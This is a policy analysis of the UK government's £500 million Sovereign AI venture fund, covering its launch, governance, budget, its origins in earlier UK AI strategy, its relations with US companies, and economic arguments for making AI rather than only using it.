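# "AI maker, not AI taker": the case for the UK's £500 million Sovereign AI fund

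## What did the government launch in April 2026?

Sovereign AI is a venture capital fund that the UK government owns and runs to invest in British artificial intelligence companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched it on 16 April 2026 with up to £500 million to spend, as part of a programme that began with the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Companies can also get time on public supercomputers and a route to government contracts, neither of which a private investor could give them.

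A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies, which is called equity investment. Most of the companies fail or grow only a little, and the fund counts on a few very large successes to make up for them. Unlike a lender, the fund has no right to be repaid, but it owns part of the company, which a body that gives grants does not. Companies raise this money in rounds. A seed round typically pays for a first product, and a Series A round for turning that product into a business. Later rounds are larger and pay for expansion.

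### The argument at the launch

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, opened the fund at the London headquarters of Wayve, a self-driving car company that grew out of research at the University of Cambridge. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) called AI "critical to our economic prosperity and non-negotiable for our national security". She said Britain therefore had to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", so that it would have more control over AI and gain more from it. In her view, the country already had the talent, the universities and more venture capital than anywhere else in Europe, but slow government held it back. The Online Safety Act, for example, had taken about eight years. She argued that the state should back British founders through a body that moved as fast as private investors, and promised that founders would "never have to choose between your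 ambition and your home".

Kendall's argument depends mainly on the step from "critical" to "maker", but she spent very little time on it. Britain imports plenty of things that its prosperity depends on, and she did not explain why AI should be different, or why becoming a maker means backing startups rather than building models in state laboratories. DSIT (2026) offered a reason that evening in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, arguing that early backing keeps "expertise, decision making and economic value at home" and makes the country less reliant on a few foreign technology giants.

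Making AI can also mean working on any layer of the AI stack, the industry's term for the energy, chips, data centres, models and applications that together produce what a user sees. A British firm may be strong in one layer and buy everything else from abroad. AI sovereignty, as the government uses the term, means having at home the infrastructure and competitive companies that Kendall (2025) described in a letter to MPs. It also means using them to gain more "resilience, choice and influence" without total self-sufficiency, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), put it in *Sovereign AI Fund*.

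Kendall's speech focused on prosperity and security. DSIT had also mentioned public services in a press statement earlier that day, which IFA Magazine's *Securing the UK's future in the modern age* (2026) reproduced almost in full. DSIT promised long-term backing for AI firms doing strategically important work, including in areas "relevant to economic growth, public services and national resilience". It said British AI startups had raised £6 billion of venture capital in 2025. Its complaint was that too many firms with promising research never turned it into a large business, rather than a general lack of money.

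The fund's website, Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, lists priority sectors by technology and field rather than by those three aims: compute and infrastructure, foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run), health and life sciences, scientific discovery, and AI safety and assurance. Health comes closest to a public service, though the pitch to founders in that sector focuses heavily on drug discovery.

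### How the fund works

DSIT called the fund a venture capital fund within government. It picks companies itself, whereas the existing state-owned British Business Bank typically puts its venture money into private funds whose managers choose the companies, as the law firm Travers Smith explained in *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*. In September 2025 the government still planned to invest through the bank, according to *Sovereign AI Unit* (Narayan, 2025). By May 2026 it had decided to invest through British Technology Investments Ltd, a company that DSIT already owned.

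Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Sovereign AI Fund: Public Appointments* that ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, and answer to Parliament for it. An investment committee, rather than ministers, chooses the companies. The board of British Technology Investments delegates this power to the committee up to a set limit, and the committee reports back every month. In a second answer that day, *Sovereign AI Fund*, Narayan (2026) said the committee would take the "vast majority" of investment decisions, while the board might decide exceptional cases. This broadly matches Kendall's promise of a committee "free from political interference". But Narayan gave no figure for the limit and did not define an exceptional case, so it is hard to tell how often large or sensitive deals would go to the board instead.

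Most of the people in charge come from private venture capital. James Wise, the chair, remains a partner at the London firm Balderton Capital, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding*. Suzanne Ashman, the managing partner, chairs the investment committee and was previously a general partner at the venture firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, according to the fund's announcement of her appointment. Joséphine Kant, the investment partner, used to work at Y Combinator, the American startup programme. When an MP asked what had prevented political connections from influencing the choice of managing partner, Narayan answered that more than 60 candidates had entered a five-stage competition in which ministers took no part. He added that Ashman stands aside from decisions that involve her own interests.

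For a company seeking investment, the fund works much like a private one. It buys shares on market terms alongside private investors, and may lead a round or join one led by another investor. In October 2026 its home page offered cheques of £1 million to £10 million. The page's summary for search engines still gave a maximum of £20 million, but the lower limit is current and also appears in Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026). Most cheques are between £5 million and £10 million and go into seed and Series A rounds, according to Tech.eu's launch report, *Sovereign AI moving at speed "Craig David would blush at"* (2026). Wise told the launch audience that the fund had met one company's founders on a Monday, done its checks on the Tuesday and made its decision on the Wednesday. He was answering investors who expected a slow bureaucracy, but his example also means that the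 fund spent one day examining a company before deciding whether to put public money into it.

The fund also offers companies computing power, and they do not have to sell any shares to qualify. Training AI models takes large numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive to buy or rent. The fund can give a company up to 1 million free GPU hours, enough to run 1,000 GPUs for about six weeks, on the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. On launch night the fund announced one equity investment and six awards of computer time, and DSIT said that about 30 more firms were in talks over access.

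In return for the computer time, some recipients gave the fund a right of first refusal, which here means an option to invest when the company next raises money. Kendall counted five such deals. DSIT reasoned that the public should share in the value its supercomputers help create. The public will get that share only if the company raises another round and the fund buys shares, possibly at a price that the free computing has pushed up.

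Firms that receive investment also get visa decisions within one working day, and the fund pays for an initial ten visas for research staff. If a startup is incorporated abroad, the fund will cover its legal fees to "flip", or reorganise as a UK limited company. The fund's staff also help companies deal with regulators and gain access to new approaches to regulation.

The launch promised early opportunities to sell to government. A budget followed on 31 August 2026, when the government opened the competition described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). Its first four challenges cover NHS productivity, defence, efficient computing and the safe use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppliers keep their intellectual property and can sell the results elsewhere, under the terms in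 Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*.

Sovereign AI also offers grants for things that many companies could use but none may want to pay for alone. Its *Strategic Assets Grants Programme* (2026) offers £1 million to £9 million towards a dataset or an automated laboratory. The grant can cover all eligible costs if the creator will not exploit the result commercially and opens it to everyone. If the creator expects to profit, the grant ordinarily covers no more than half of those costs, and private sources must fund the rest.

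### Where the £500 million goes

More than half of the headline £500 million appears to be for research and development support, which includes grants, although Wise wrote in February 2026 that the fund was "not a grant-making institution". Computer Weekly's *UK government's £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* (2026) quoted the remark at the launch.

DSIT did not state in its launch release whether the £282 million research and development offer was part of the £500 million or additional to it. The fund's website suggests it is additional, since it describes the grants programme as one that "sits alongside our fund". But Narayan suggested it is included when he told MPs in June 2026 that the fund, with around £500 million behind it, "combines equity investment, access to public compute, R&D funding" and other help. *From strategy to spend* (2026), by the law firm CMS,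 likewise places the grants programme within the unit that has up to £500 million. A minister's account to Parliament is better evidence than marketing copy, so the £282 million is most likely part of the £500 million. The grants programme (up to £160 million) and the contracts competition (up to £100 million) would account for most of the £282 million, if both draw on it.

Subtraction leaves at most about £218 million for buying shares, because staff, visas and perhaps some of the computing may have to come out of it as well. The department's budget is consistent with that figure. For 2026–27, DSIT (2026) set aside £49.8 million for the fund under "financial transactions", the Treasury's heading for spending such as loans and share purchases. Four years at that rate would come to £199 million. The match is only suggestive, because the same table lists a separate £60 million for British Technology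 Investments without showing whether any of it is for AI companies.

The £500 million probably covers four years. The money became available in April 2026, the department's capital budgets run to 2029–30, and the grants programme lasts four years. Spread evenly, that is £125 million a year, of which perhaps £55 million would buy shares.

These sums are tight for what Wise plans. 150sec reported that he told an interviewer the fund would invest directly in 40 to 50 companies, mostly at £5 million to £10 million each. Dividing £218 million among that many companies gives an average of £4.4 million to £5.5 million and leaves nothing to invest again in the ones that do well.

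The autumn 2026 Budget eased this somewhat. The Chancellor added £140 million and a new focus on physical and industrial AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). The addition was more than double the £60 million reported beforehand in Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026). If the fund spent all of it on shares, the average would rise to between £7 million and £9 million per company, but the Cabinet Office did not say how the fund would divide the money.

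The fund's "up to £500 million" is a maximum, with no guaranteed minimum. Parliament approves departmental spending one year at a time, and a government can revise its plans for later years. By the end of May 2026, the only money for shares that DSIT had put to Parliament was the £49.8 million for 2026–27. That sum is partly protected because DSIT needs the Treasury's permission to use savings from it to fill gaps elsewhere. The grants programme opened with £9 million and could grow to £160 million only with approvals that the government had not yet given.

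## Where did the slogan come from, and how does the fund fit earlier UK AI strategy?

The slogan was 15 months old when Kendall used it at the fund's launch. It comes from DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote at the request of Keir Starmer's new government. Clifford grouped 50 recommendations under three goals. The government should build the foundations of AI (computing power, data, skilled people and workable regulation), get AI into use quickly across public services and private firms, and "position the UK to be an AI maker, not an AI taker".

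Clifford used the slogan both with and without "just" in the same document, so Kendall's later wording, "not just an AI taker", was not a new retreat. Without "just", the slogan seems to rule out relying on foreign AI, but Clifford did not propose that. He wrote that Britain did not need to own or operate all the computing power it would use, and he wanted agreements with friendly countries to supply some of it. With "just", the slogan allows Britain to keep buying AI from abroad while also having strong companies of its own. Starmer came closer to the stricter version in his foreword to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). He predicted that some countries would export AI breakthroughs while others would be "left to buy" them, and promised that Britain would be among the exporters.

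Clifford's third goal was for Britain to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Britain should also have "true national champions at critical layers of the AI stack", which are domestic companies that the state helps to compete with the best in the world. These would let it profit from AI and have some influence over the technology's values, safety and governance. Since American companies build most frontier models, the same goal included both courting foreign firms and backing British ones.

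He defended the spending as an "asymmetric bet", one with much more to gain than to lose. If AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from using existing AI and from its investment in infrastructure and talent. If progress continued, a country with a stake in advanced AI would help make the decisions that shape science, technology and work, while other countries would see those decisions made abroad.

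This argument works better for Clifford's first two goals than for national champions. Data centres and trained people keep much of their value if progress slows, but shares in a company trying to reach the frontier may not. Even if progress continues, a stake in a company that falls behind brings neither profit nor influence. The bet on champions therefore depends both on AI advancing quickly and on the state choosing well, or at least backing enough companies that one succeeds.

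Clifford accepted that this would take an unusually active government. He did not expect private investors alone to finance a challenger to the leading AI companies, especially over the following two to three years. His models were Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, which steered investment towards chosen industries. Economists still disagree about how much of Japan's growth the ministry caused, and both agencies had far more at their disposal than a venture fund.

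### What Clifford asked for and what the government built

Recommendation 50, the last in the plan, called for a unit named UK Sovereign AI, whose mandate would be "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI". It would decide which areas of AI research mattered most and make concentrated bets on them. It could start companies, invest in existing ones or form joint ventures with firms already at the frontier. In return for the state's help, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed.

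The government agreed to the recommendation on the day it published the plan, but it promised something narrower. DSIT described a "new function" that would help companies with computing capacity, data, recruitment and contacts in the security services, and did not mention buying shares. The Industrial Strategy of June 2025 provided the money, and that September Narayan told MPs that the unit had up to £500 million to turn promising companies into "national AI champions". The table compares the recommendation with the response and with the fund as it stood in late 2026.

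| | Recommendation 50 | Response, January 2025 | The fund in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Direct investment in companies | Not mentioned | Shares, with cheques of £1 million to £10 million |
| Building companies | Joint ventures, incubation and spin-outs | Not mentioned | Not part of its advertised offer |
| Computing | Sites for data centres, and access through allies | Support through AI Growth Zones, areas with faster planning and power for data centres | Free time on public supercomputers |
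| Data | Access to the state's most valuable datasets | A promise to explore access | Grants to create new datasets |
| People | Recruiting founders and their teams from abroad | Help with relocation | Fast visa decisions and some paid visas |
| National security | Deep collaboration | Help in building relationships | A defence challenge in the contracts competition |
| Return for the state | Profit, and influence over frontier AI | A "stake" | Shares, and sometimes an option to buy them later |

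The government has set up most of the practical help in some form, but not a way to gain influence over companies at the frontier, and investments of this size are unlikely to provide it. The chip designer Fractile, for example, was worth over £5 billion when the fund invested in November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). At that price, £10 million would buy less than 0.2% of the company. A stake bought at the seed stage would be larger, though later funding rounds usually shrink it.

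The fund's investments are not very concentrated either. Wise plans to back 40 to 50 companies, and the fund's home page, UK Sovereign AI Fund, lists five broad fields and every stage from "Pre-Seed to Growth". That is normal for a venture fund, but it differs from concentrating state support on a few technologies. The stated aim has changed too. In *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), DSIT still spoke of a stake in frontier AI, but said the unit would help companies lead in "critical parts of the AI value chain". That is a more realistic target for £500 million, because a British firm could lead in one kind of chip or scientific model without matching the largest American laboratories.

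DSIT called the April 2026 launch the "next phase" of the unit, which had existed inside the department since 2025, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). In its first year, the unit acted more like a research funder. DSIT reported that the unit had given computing time to MACE, a University of Cambridge model that simulates materials atom by atom, and £8 million to OpenBind, a consortium producing data for drug discovery. It had also expanded a fellowship for AI researchers.

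### Earlier plans, from 2018 to 2024

British governments had been publishing AI plans since 2018, and had put most of the money into research, training and computers. In April of that year, Theresa May's government agreed the AI Sector Deal with industry. The deal was worth about £950 million, including contributions from companies and universities, and about £600 million of the total was newly allocated. It aimed to make Britain a leading place to develop AI, largely by training more specialists. It also set up an Office for AI within government and an AI Council of outside advisers. DSIT has since absorbed the office, and the government closed the council in 2023.

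Boris Johnson's government followed in September 2021 with the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan to make Britain an AI "superpower", a word Starmer used again in 2025. The strategy included no comparable new funding, although ministers pointed to £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014. Its main influence on the fund was indirect, through ministers' promise to find out whether Britain had enough computing power. An independent review recommended a national computing resource for AI in March 2023, and the government then created the AI Research Resource, whose GPU hours the fund now gives to startups.

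Sovereignty became an explicit aim in April 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build "sovereign" capability in large general-purpose models and encourage their safe use. Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run it. Within months the taskforce turned to the dangers of advanced models. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and later the AI Security Institute. According to DSIT, by January 2026 the institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models. It is a real national capability, and other countries have copied it. But it studies models built by private, mostly American companies, so the 2023 promise of sovereign capability did not produce a British AI maker.

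Policy on supercomputers has been less steady. In August 2024 Starmer's government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that Sunak's government had announced: £800 million for a very large supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million to expand the AI Research Resource. The new ministers said their predecessors had never budgeted for the money. Clifford was already working on his plan, which Starmer had commissioned within days of the July election. In January 2025 Clifford recommended expanding the resource at least twentyfold by 2030, and the government agreed. It revived the Edinburgh machine in June 2025 with up to £750 million, but researchers had lost most of a year. By January 2026 DSIT put its total commitment to expanding public computing at £2 billion, more than the £1.3 billion shelved in 2024.

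The cancellation did not affect Isambard-AI and Dawn, the two machines that matter most to the fund. Sunak's Conservative government had already committed the money for both, so it was partly responsible for the free computing that Kendall offered founders in 2026.

In its launch statement, reproduced by IFA Magazine, DSIT described the fund as a shift "from fragmented support to focused, long-term backing" of AI companies. The contrast between fragmented and focused support is fair, because earlier plans spread their money over universities, training schemes and research councils, while the fund can offer a single company investment, computing and visas. But the state had bought shares in technology companies before. The British Business Bank has invested directly in research-heavy firms since 2021 through a £375 million programme called Future Fund: Breakthrough. The fund differs in that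 it works only on AI and can offer computing time as well as investment. The idea of hiring investors to run a small, fast unit inside government came from the taskforces.

The "long-term" claim is harder to accept because, since 2018, ministers have closed, merged or redirected most of the bodies they created for AI, usually within about five years. A seed investment can easily take ten years to pay off, which is longer than any of those bodies lasted in its original form.

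### Does courting American companies contradict the slogan?

While setting up the unit, the government also made agreements with the American companies that the unit was meant to make Britain less dependent on. In February 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and announced this as the work of the new Sovereign AI unit. It signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI in July. Neither obliged the government to buy anything. The Anthropic agreement followed from recommendation 50, in which Clifford had listed partnerships with existing frontier companies among the unit's tasks.

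The largest agreement came in September 2025, when Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal during President Trump's state visit. The deal is a non-binding commitment to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time, most of it from Microsoft. That is roughly 60 times the fund's maximum, although much of it was for data centres rather than for British companies. In December the United States suspended work on the deal because of wider disagreements over trade.

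One of the projects from that week was Stargate UK, which OpenAI planned with the American chipmaker Nvidia and the British data centre company Nscale. It was to start with up to 8,000 GPUs and might have grown to 31,000. OpenAI said the project would contribute to British sovereignty by letting its models run on computers in Britain for work where legal jurisdiction mattered. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, days before Kendall opened the fund.

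In November 2025 the government named Wise as the unit's chair and promised to spend up to £100 million as an early customer for British AI chips that met its standard. Clifford had suggested advance commitments of this kind in recommendation 50.

Ministers see no contradiction between the two policies. In January, Kendall (2026) argued in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* that AI was too important for Britain "to depend entirely on other countries", especially in defence, financial services and healthcare. But she also said Britain should aim to win the race to adopt AI, rather than try to outrun the United States or China on data centres. She set out the security case on 28 April in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. Figueiredo and Lauwereys (2026) reported in *UK unveils plan to back British AI hardware* that she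 repeated the slogan that day and said it was not too late to challenge American and Chinese dominance in AI chips. The £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan followed in June, according to University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. TechRepublic's *UK Government Announces Plans to Grow National AI Infrastructure* quoted Kendall as saying the government had no wish to undermine Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship with the US". She also wanted closer partnerships with Germany, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

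Clifford's plan gives a more detailed answer, dividing the computing power Britain would need into three parts. The state would own or allocate "sovereign" computing, for national priorities and for emergencies in which the market failed. Private companies, including foreign ones, would own "domestic" computing on British soil, and allies would supply the rest. He expected the sovereign part to be the smallest. On this view, an American data centre in Britain fits the slogan because it brings jobs and capacity that the state could not afford, while public machines cover the most essential needs.

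Stargate UK tests that reasoning. The pause took away no computing that Britain already had, and the fund could not have replaced what was planned, since it does not build data centres on that scale. But the pause showed that computing that counts as domestic can depend on a decision in San Francisco. Given that risk, Clifford's scheme works only if the sovereign part is large enough for essential needs, and he wrote that there was no precise way to work out the proportions.

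American investment can also help British startups, and the fund's own deals rely on it. A British company with American shareholders is still a British maker, at least until one of them buys it outright. American investors including Lightspeed and CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company, joined the fund in Fractile's round. Kendall also pointed to a $1.1 billion round for the British company Ineffable Intelligence, in which the fund invested alongside Sequoia and Nvidia.

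The two policies do conflict when British and American companies compete for the same customer, and the most important of those customers is the government. Dina (2026) reported in *UK tech chief wants pension funds to back AI startups* that American companies still dominated the government's AI contracts in June 2026. Every time a department builds its services around an American model, it becomes harder for a British company to win that work later. In October 2026 the government announced more money for the fund together with a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The credits will probably cost the two companies much less than that to provide. British scientists will get some of the best models available, but they will also learn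 to work with American products. In the same announcement, Narayan warned against relying entirely on "technology built overseas".

"Entirely" in these statements and "just" in the slogan both make the policy consistent, because they are compatible with almost any amount of buying from abroad. They also make it hard to tell whether the policy is succeeding. Ministers have not said how much dependence would be too much, or which layers of the stack must have a British supplier.

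### Who runs the fund after DSIT?

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and on his first day in office abolished DSIT, which was just over three years old. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) justified this by describing technology as the foundation of all industry and public services rather than a separate sector. The AI Security Institute and overall AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, most of science and innovation to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and digital government to the culture department. The document did not mention the fund.

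Ruth Anderson, a government minister in the House of Lords, told peers that the Sovereign AI Unit would move to the business department, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'* reported the same, but Raconteur described the fund's governance as split between the business department and the Cabinet Office. A letter from ministers to a parliamentary committee in September partly clarified the division. The business department would handle AI growth, investment and infrastructure, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, and an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, would lead on strategy. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) added that some of DSIT's functions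 had still not been permanently reassigned after seven weeks.

The fund most likely belongs to the business department and takes its broad direction from the Cabinet Office. Narayan, who remained AI minister and now attends Cabinet, works for both departments. The two departments and the British Business Bank jointly announced the fund's investment in Fractile, with quotations from Narayan and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds.

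Many of the people who had built up AI policy disliked the change. Clifford called it "a big mistake", according to Raconteur, and Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop argued that DSIT had been able to consider AI together with digital government and other new technologies, and had only just recovered from the upheaval of being set up. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, said such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI". Another peer, Mike Dixon, asked whether the changes meant that Britain would now concentrate on a few areas of strength, given that it spends roughly 0.3% of what the leading AI companies do. Anderson replied that technology-driven growth was a priority,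 but did not name any areas.

The fund seems to have fared better in the reorganisation of departments than critics feared. Between August and November 2026 it opened its contracts competition, received more money in the Budget and took part in Fractile's funding round. Its design probably helped. Kendall had promised in January that the unit would be a standalone team with "maximum autonomy", and an investment committee can keep choosing companies while ministers rearrange the departments above it. The business department may even suit the fund, since Burnham also moved the Investment Security Unit there, which screens foreign takeovers for national security risks, and promised closer links with the British Business Bank. But the fund was designed to give founders a single route into government. The AI Security Institute now answers to the Cabinet Office and the Government Digital Service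 to the culture department, so a startup that wants its model tested or its software adopted across government has to deal with three departments instead of mainly one.

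## Does a country gain more from making AI than from using it?

The economic case for the fund is that AI companies will earn large profits, and that these profits, along with the jobs, taxes and know-how that come with them, will stay mostly in the countries where the companies have their headquarters. On this view, a country without such companies will have to pay foreigners for a technology that it needs but cannot shape. Ministers have mostly left this argument implicit, but Liz Kendall relied on it in her speech to London Tech Week in June 2026, when she said Britain must "reap more of the economic benefits AI brings right here in the UK".

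Her evidence for the profits was indirect. She pointed to the growth of the AI chip market, the $220 million that the British chip designers Fractile and OLIX had each raised, and Wayve's valuation of £6.6 billion. Those figures reflect what investors expect the companies to earn rather than actual profits.

Kendall used the example of Inmos, a chip company with headquarters in Bristol and a factory in Newport, to argue that the gains stay at home. James Callaghan's government put £50 million into the company in the 1970s, and she credited it with starting the chip industry that Bristol and South Wales have today. Inmos is a single example, chosen because it turned out well. It supports her claim for know-how but not for profits, because Margaret Thatcher's government sold the company in 1984 and it later became part of a Franco-Italian chipmaker.

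Profits are harder to keep in the country than know-how because they belong to shareholders, who may live abroad. If a British AI company has American investors, much of its profit will go to Americans. A British pension fund that owns shares in Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, already has a claim on part of Nvidia's profit. Britain could therefore share in AI profits without making any AI. Owning foreign shares would not bring it the jobs, tax revenue or skilled people that come with making AI, so the case for making AI depends mainly on those benefits, and ministers have given few figures for them.

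As evidence for the last step, Kendall said at the Royal United Services Institute that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. That is good evidence that Britain has few suppliers to choose from, but it doesn't show that buying from them makes Britain poorer, because a business that pays for an AI model usually expects to gain more from the model than it costs.

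Kendall also compared her policy to British Olympic funding, which concentrated on the strongest sports and took the team from 36th in the medals table to second in two decades. The comparison overlooks that a country can grow rich by using technology invented elsewhere, whereas it gets nothing from other countries' medals.

### How much do innovators keep?

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, tried to measure how innovators and everyone else divide the gains from new technology. His 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, covered American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If a company finds a cheaper way to make something and doesn't cut its price, it keeps the whole saving as extra profit. Once rivals copy the method, competition pushes the price down and the saving passes to customers. Nordhaus therefore compared productivity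 growth with the profits companies earned beyond a normal return on their capital.

Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and that this advantage then shrank by about a fifth each year. Over an innovation's life, they kept about 2.2% of its total value. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) extended the work to major industries and again concluded that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

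Nordhaus's figure of 2.2% is open to some doubt. The blogger at Econlib (2004) could not follow how Nordhaus had reached it and would not have treated it as exact. The blogger was not very surprised by it, though, since corporate profits were only 10% to 15% of American GDP and much of that was the return on ordinary investment. The result depends on what counts as a normal return, which nobody can observe directly. It is also an average over thousands of improvements, most of them easier to copy than an advanced chip. Nordhaus also counted profits but not inventors' wages.

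Even so, his estimate allows a rough calculation for Britain, which accounts for about 3% of the world economy. If AI brought the world benefits of £1,000 billion a year, its makers would keep £22 billion. If British companies made 5% of the world's AI, they would keep £1.1 billion of that. If Britain used AI in proportion to the size of its economy, British users would gain about £29 billion. Making 5% of the world's AI would be worth more to Britain than doing 3% of the world's AI use only if makers kept over 37% of the benefits, about 17 times Nordhaus's estimate.

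Britain can both make and use AI, and would get most of the £29 billion even without AI companies of its own. The calculation helps in deciding where to put extra effort. On these figures, using AI 4% better would bring in as much as winning a twentieth of world AI production, before counting wages and any benefits to neighbouring companies.

### Ding's history of powerful countries

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reached a similar conclusion from history. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. Ding argued that a country gets ahead by spreading such a technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, and not, as many scholars had argued, by dominating the newest industries. Spreading it, in his view, takes large numbers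 of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

Ding tested the two explanations on three industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and mass production across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, yet computers spread further through the American economy, and American productivity grew faster in the 1990s. He then checked whether the pattern held in statistics on computing skills and computer use in a larger group of countries.

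In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debated Ding's book with him. Daniel Drezner found the history persuasive but of little use to a politician, because a technology can take decades to raise productivity and nobody can be sure in advance which ones will spread. David Kang thought Japan had failed to catch up simply because it had half as many people as America. Ding answered that Japan's economy had reached 71% of the size of America's, which made it a serious rival. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether dependence on foreign platforms could slow the spread of a technology. The book does not settle this question, which matters a good deal for Britain.

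Ding's cases count less against the fund because the countries that did best at using each technology were also large producers of it. Britain built its own steam engines, and America built its own machine tools and computers. His history therefore shows that being first to invent is not enough, but not that a country can import nearly everything and do just as well.

Ding also argued in the debate that the few companies that gain a lot from support for a leading industry have more reason to ask for help than the many people who each gain a little from policies that spread a technology. This may explain some of the appeal of national champions.

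Kendall accepts much of this. On 8 June 2026, the day her department published its AI Hardware Plan, she said the countries that gain most from a new technology include those that adopt it "the broadest and the deepest" (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, 2026). She announced just over £200 million to help businesses and workers use AI, compared with £1.1 billion for hardware. The gap overstates how much she favours hardware, since businesses pay for most adoption themselves and the government already had a programme to train 10 million people in AI skills by 2030. But she did not explain why extra money would do more good if spent on chips rather than training.

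The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, favoured using AI more firmly. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argued that for many countries wide deployment would bring "far greater returns" than trying to train the most advanced models. They did not quantify those returns. The institute has also received large donations from Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing to governments. Their argument applies better to frontier models than to the fund, which mostly backs smaller and more specialised companies.

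### Is AI different from earlier technologies?

Nordhaus's 2.2% comes from markets where rivals could usually catch up. AI may be harder to copy because it needs so much money, computing power and energy. The United States and China together hold more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to Song and colleagues. The Council for Science and Technology, a group of independent advisers to the government, reports in *Advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025) that in chips, one supplier has about 90% of the market and a gross margin of 75%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after a company has paid to have its product made. A margin of 75% is exceptional for hardware, and the council thought it too high to last.

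AI models look more like Nordhaus's ordinary case. In her speech on security, Kendall said that powerful open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, were "rapidly following the frontier". If a free model can soon match an expensive one, the expensive model's maker has to cut its price, and most of the gain passes to customers, wherever they live.

Makers of the newest models can still charge more until the free ones catch up. But even free models run on chips, so chip sellers earn money whichever model a customer picks. This supports the government's decision to concentrate on hardware more than it supports backing British makers of large models, although chip profits will shrink too if the council is right about margins.

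A more serious challenge to Nordhaus is that AI can do people's jobs. Wei and Solingen asked whether this sets it apart from earlier general-purpose technologies. If a British insurer replaces 1,000 staff with an American AI system, some of the money that went to British wages and income tax goes to an American company instead. How much depends on competition. If several companies sell equally good systems, the price will fall towards the cost of running them, and the insurer and its customers will keep most of the saving. If only one company has a system that good, it could charge almost as much as the staff cost. The makers' share could then be far above 2.2%, and a country with no AI companies would struggle to tax it.

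Having data centres at home is no substitute for making the equipment inside them. Song and colleagues pointed out that Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, and the Council for Science and Technology warned that Britain might fill its new data centres with processors from a single dominant supplier. Much of the money spent on equipping them would then go abroad, which lends some support to the case for making AI hardware. The gains from adopting AI may also be slow to appear. As Drezner recalled, the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains showed up only in the 1990s.

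Supporters of the fund can also argue that successful companies help other companies nearby. Workers change jobs and take ideas with them, and specialist suppliers move in. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) compared American counties that had won a large new factory with counties that had narrowly lost it. Five years later, existing factories in the winning counties were about 12% more productive than they would otherwise have been, and those that shared workers and technology with the new factory gained most. In Britain, Lee and Clarke (2019) found that ten new high-technology jobs in an area led to about seven more in local services. Neither study was about AI startups, which are much smaller than the factories in the American study and can fail before any cluster forms. But these local benefits are probably the best economic argument for the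 fund, because Britain could not get them by importing AI or buying foreign shares.

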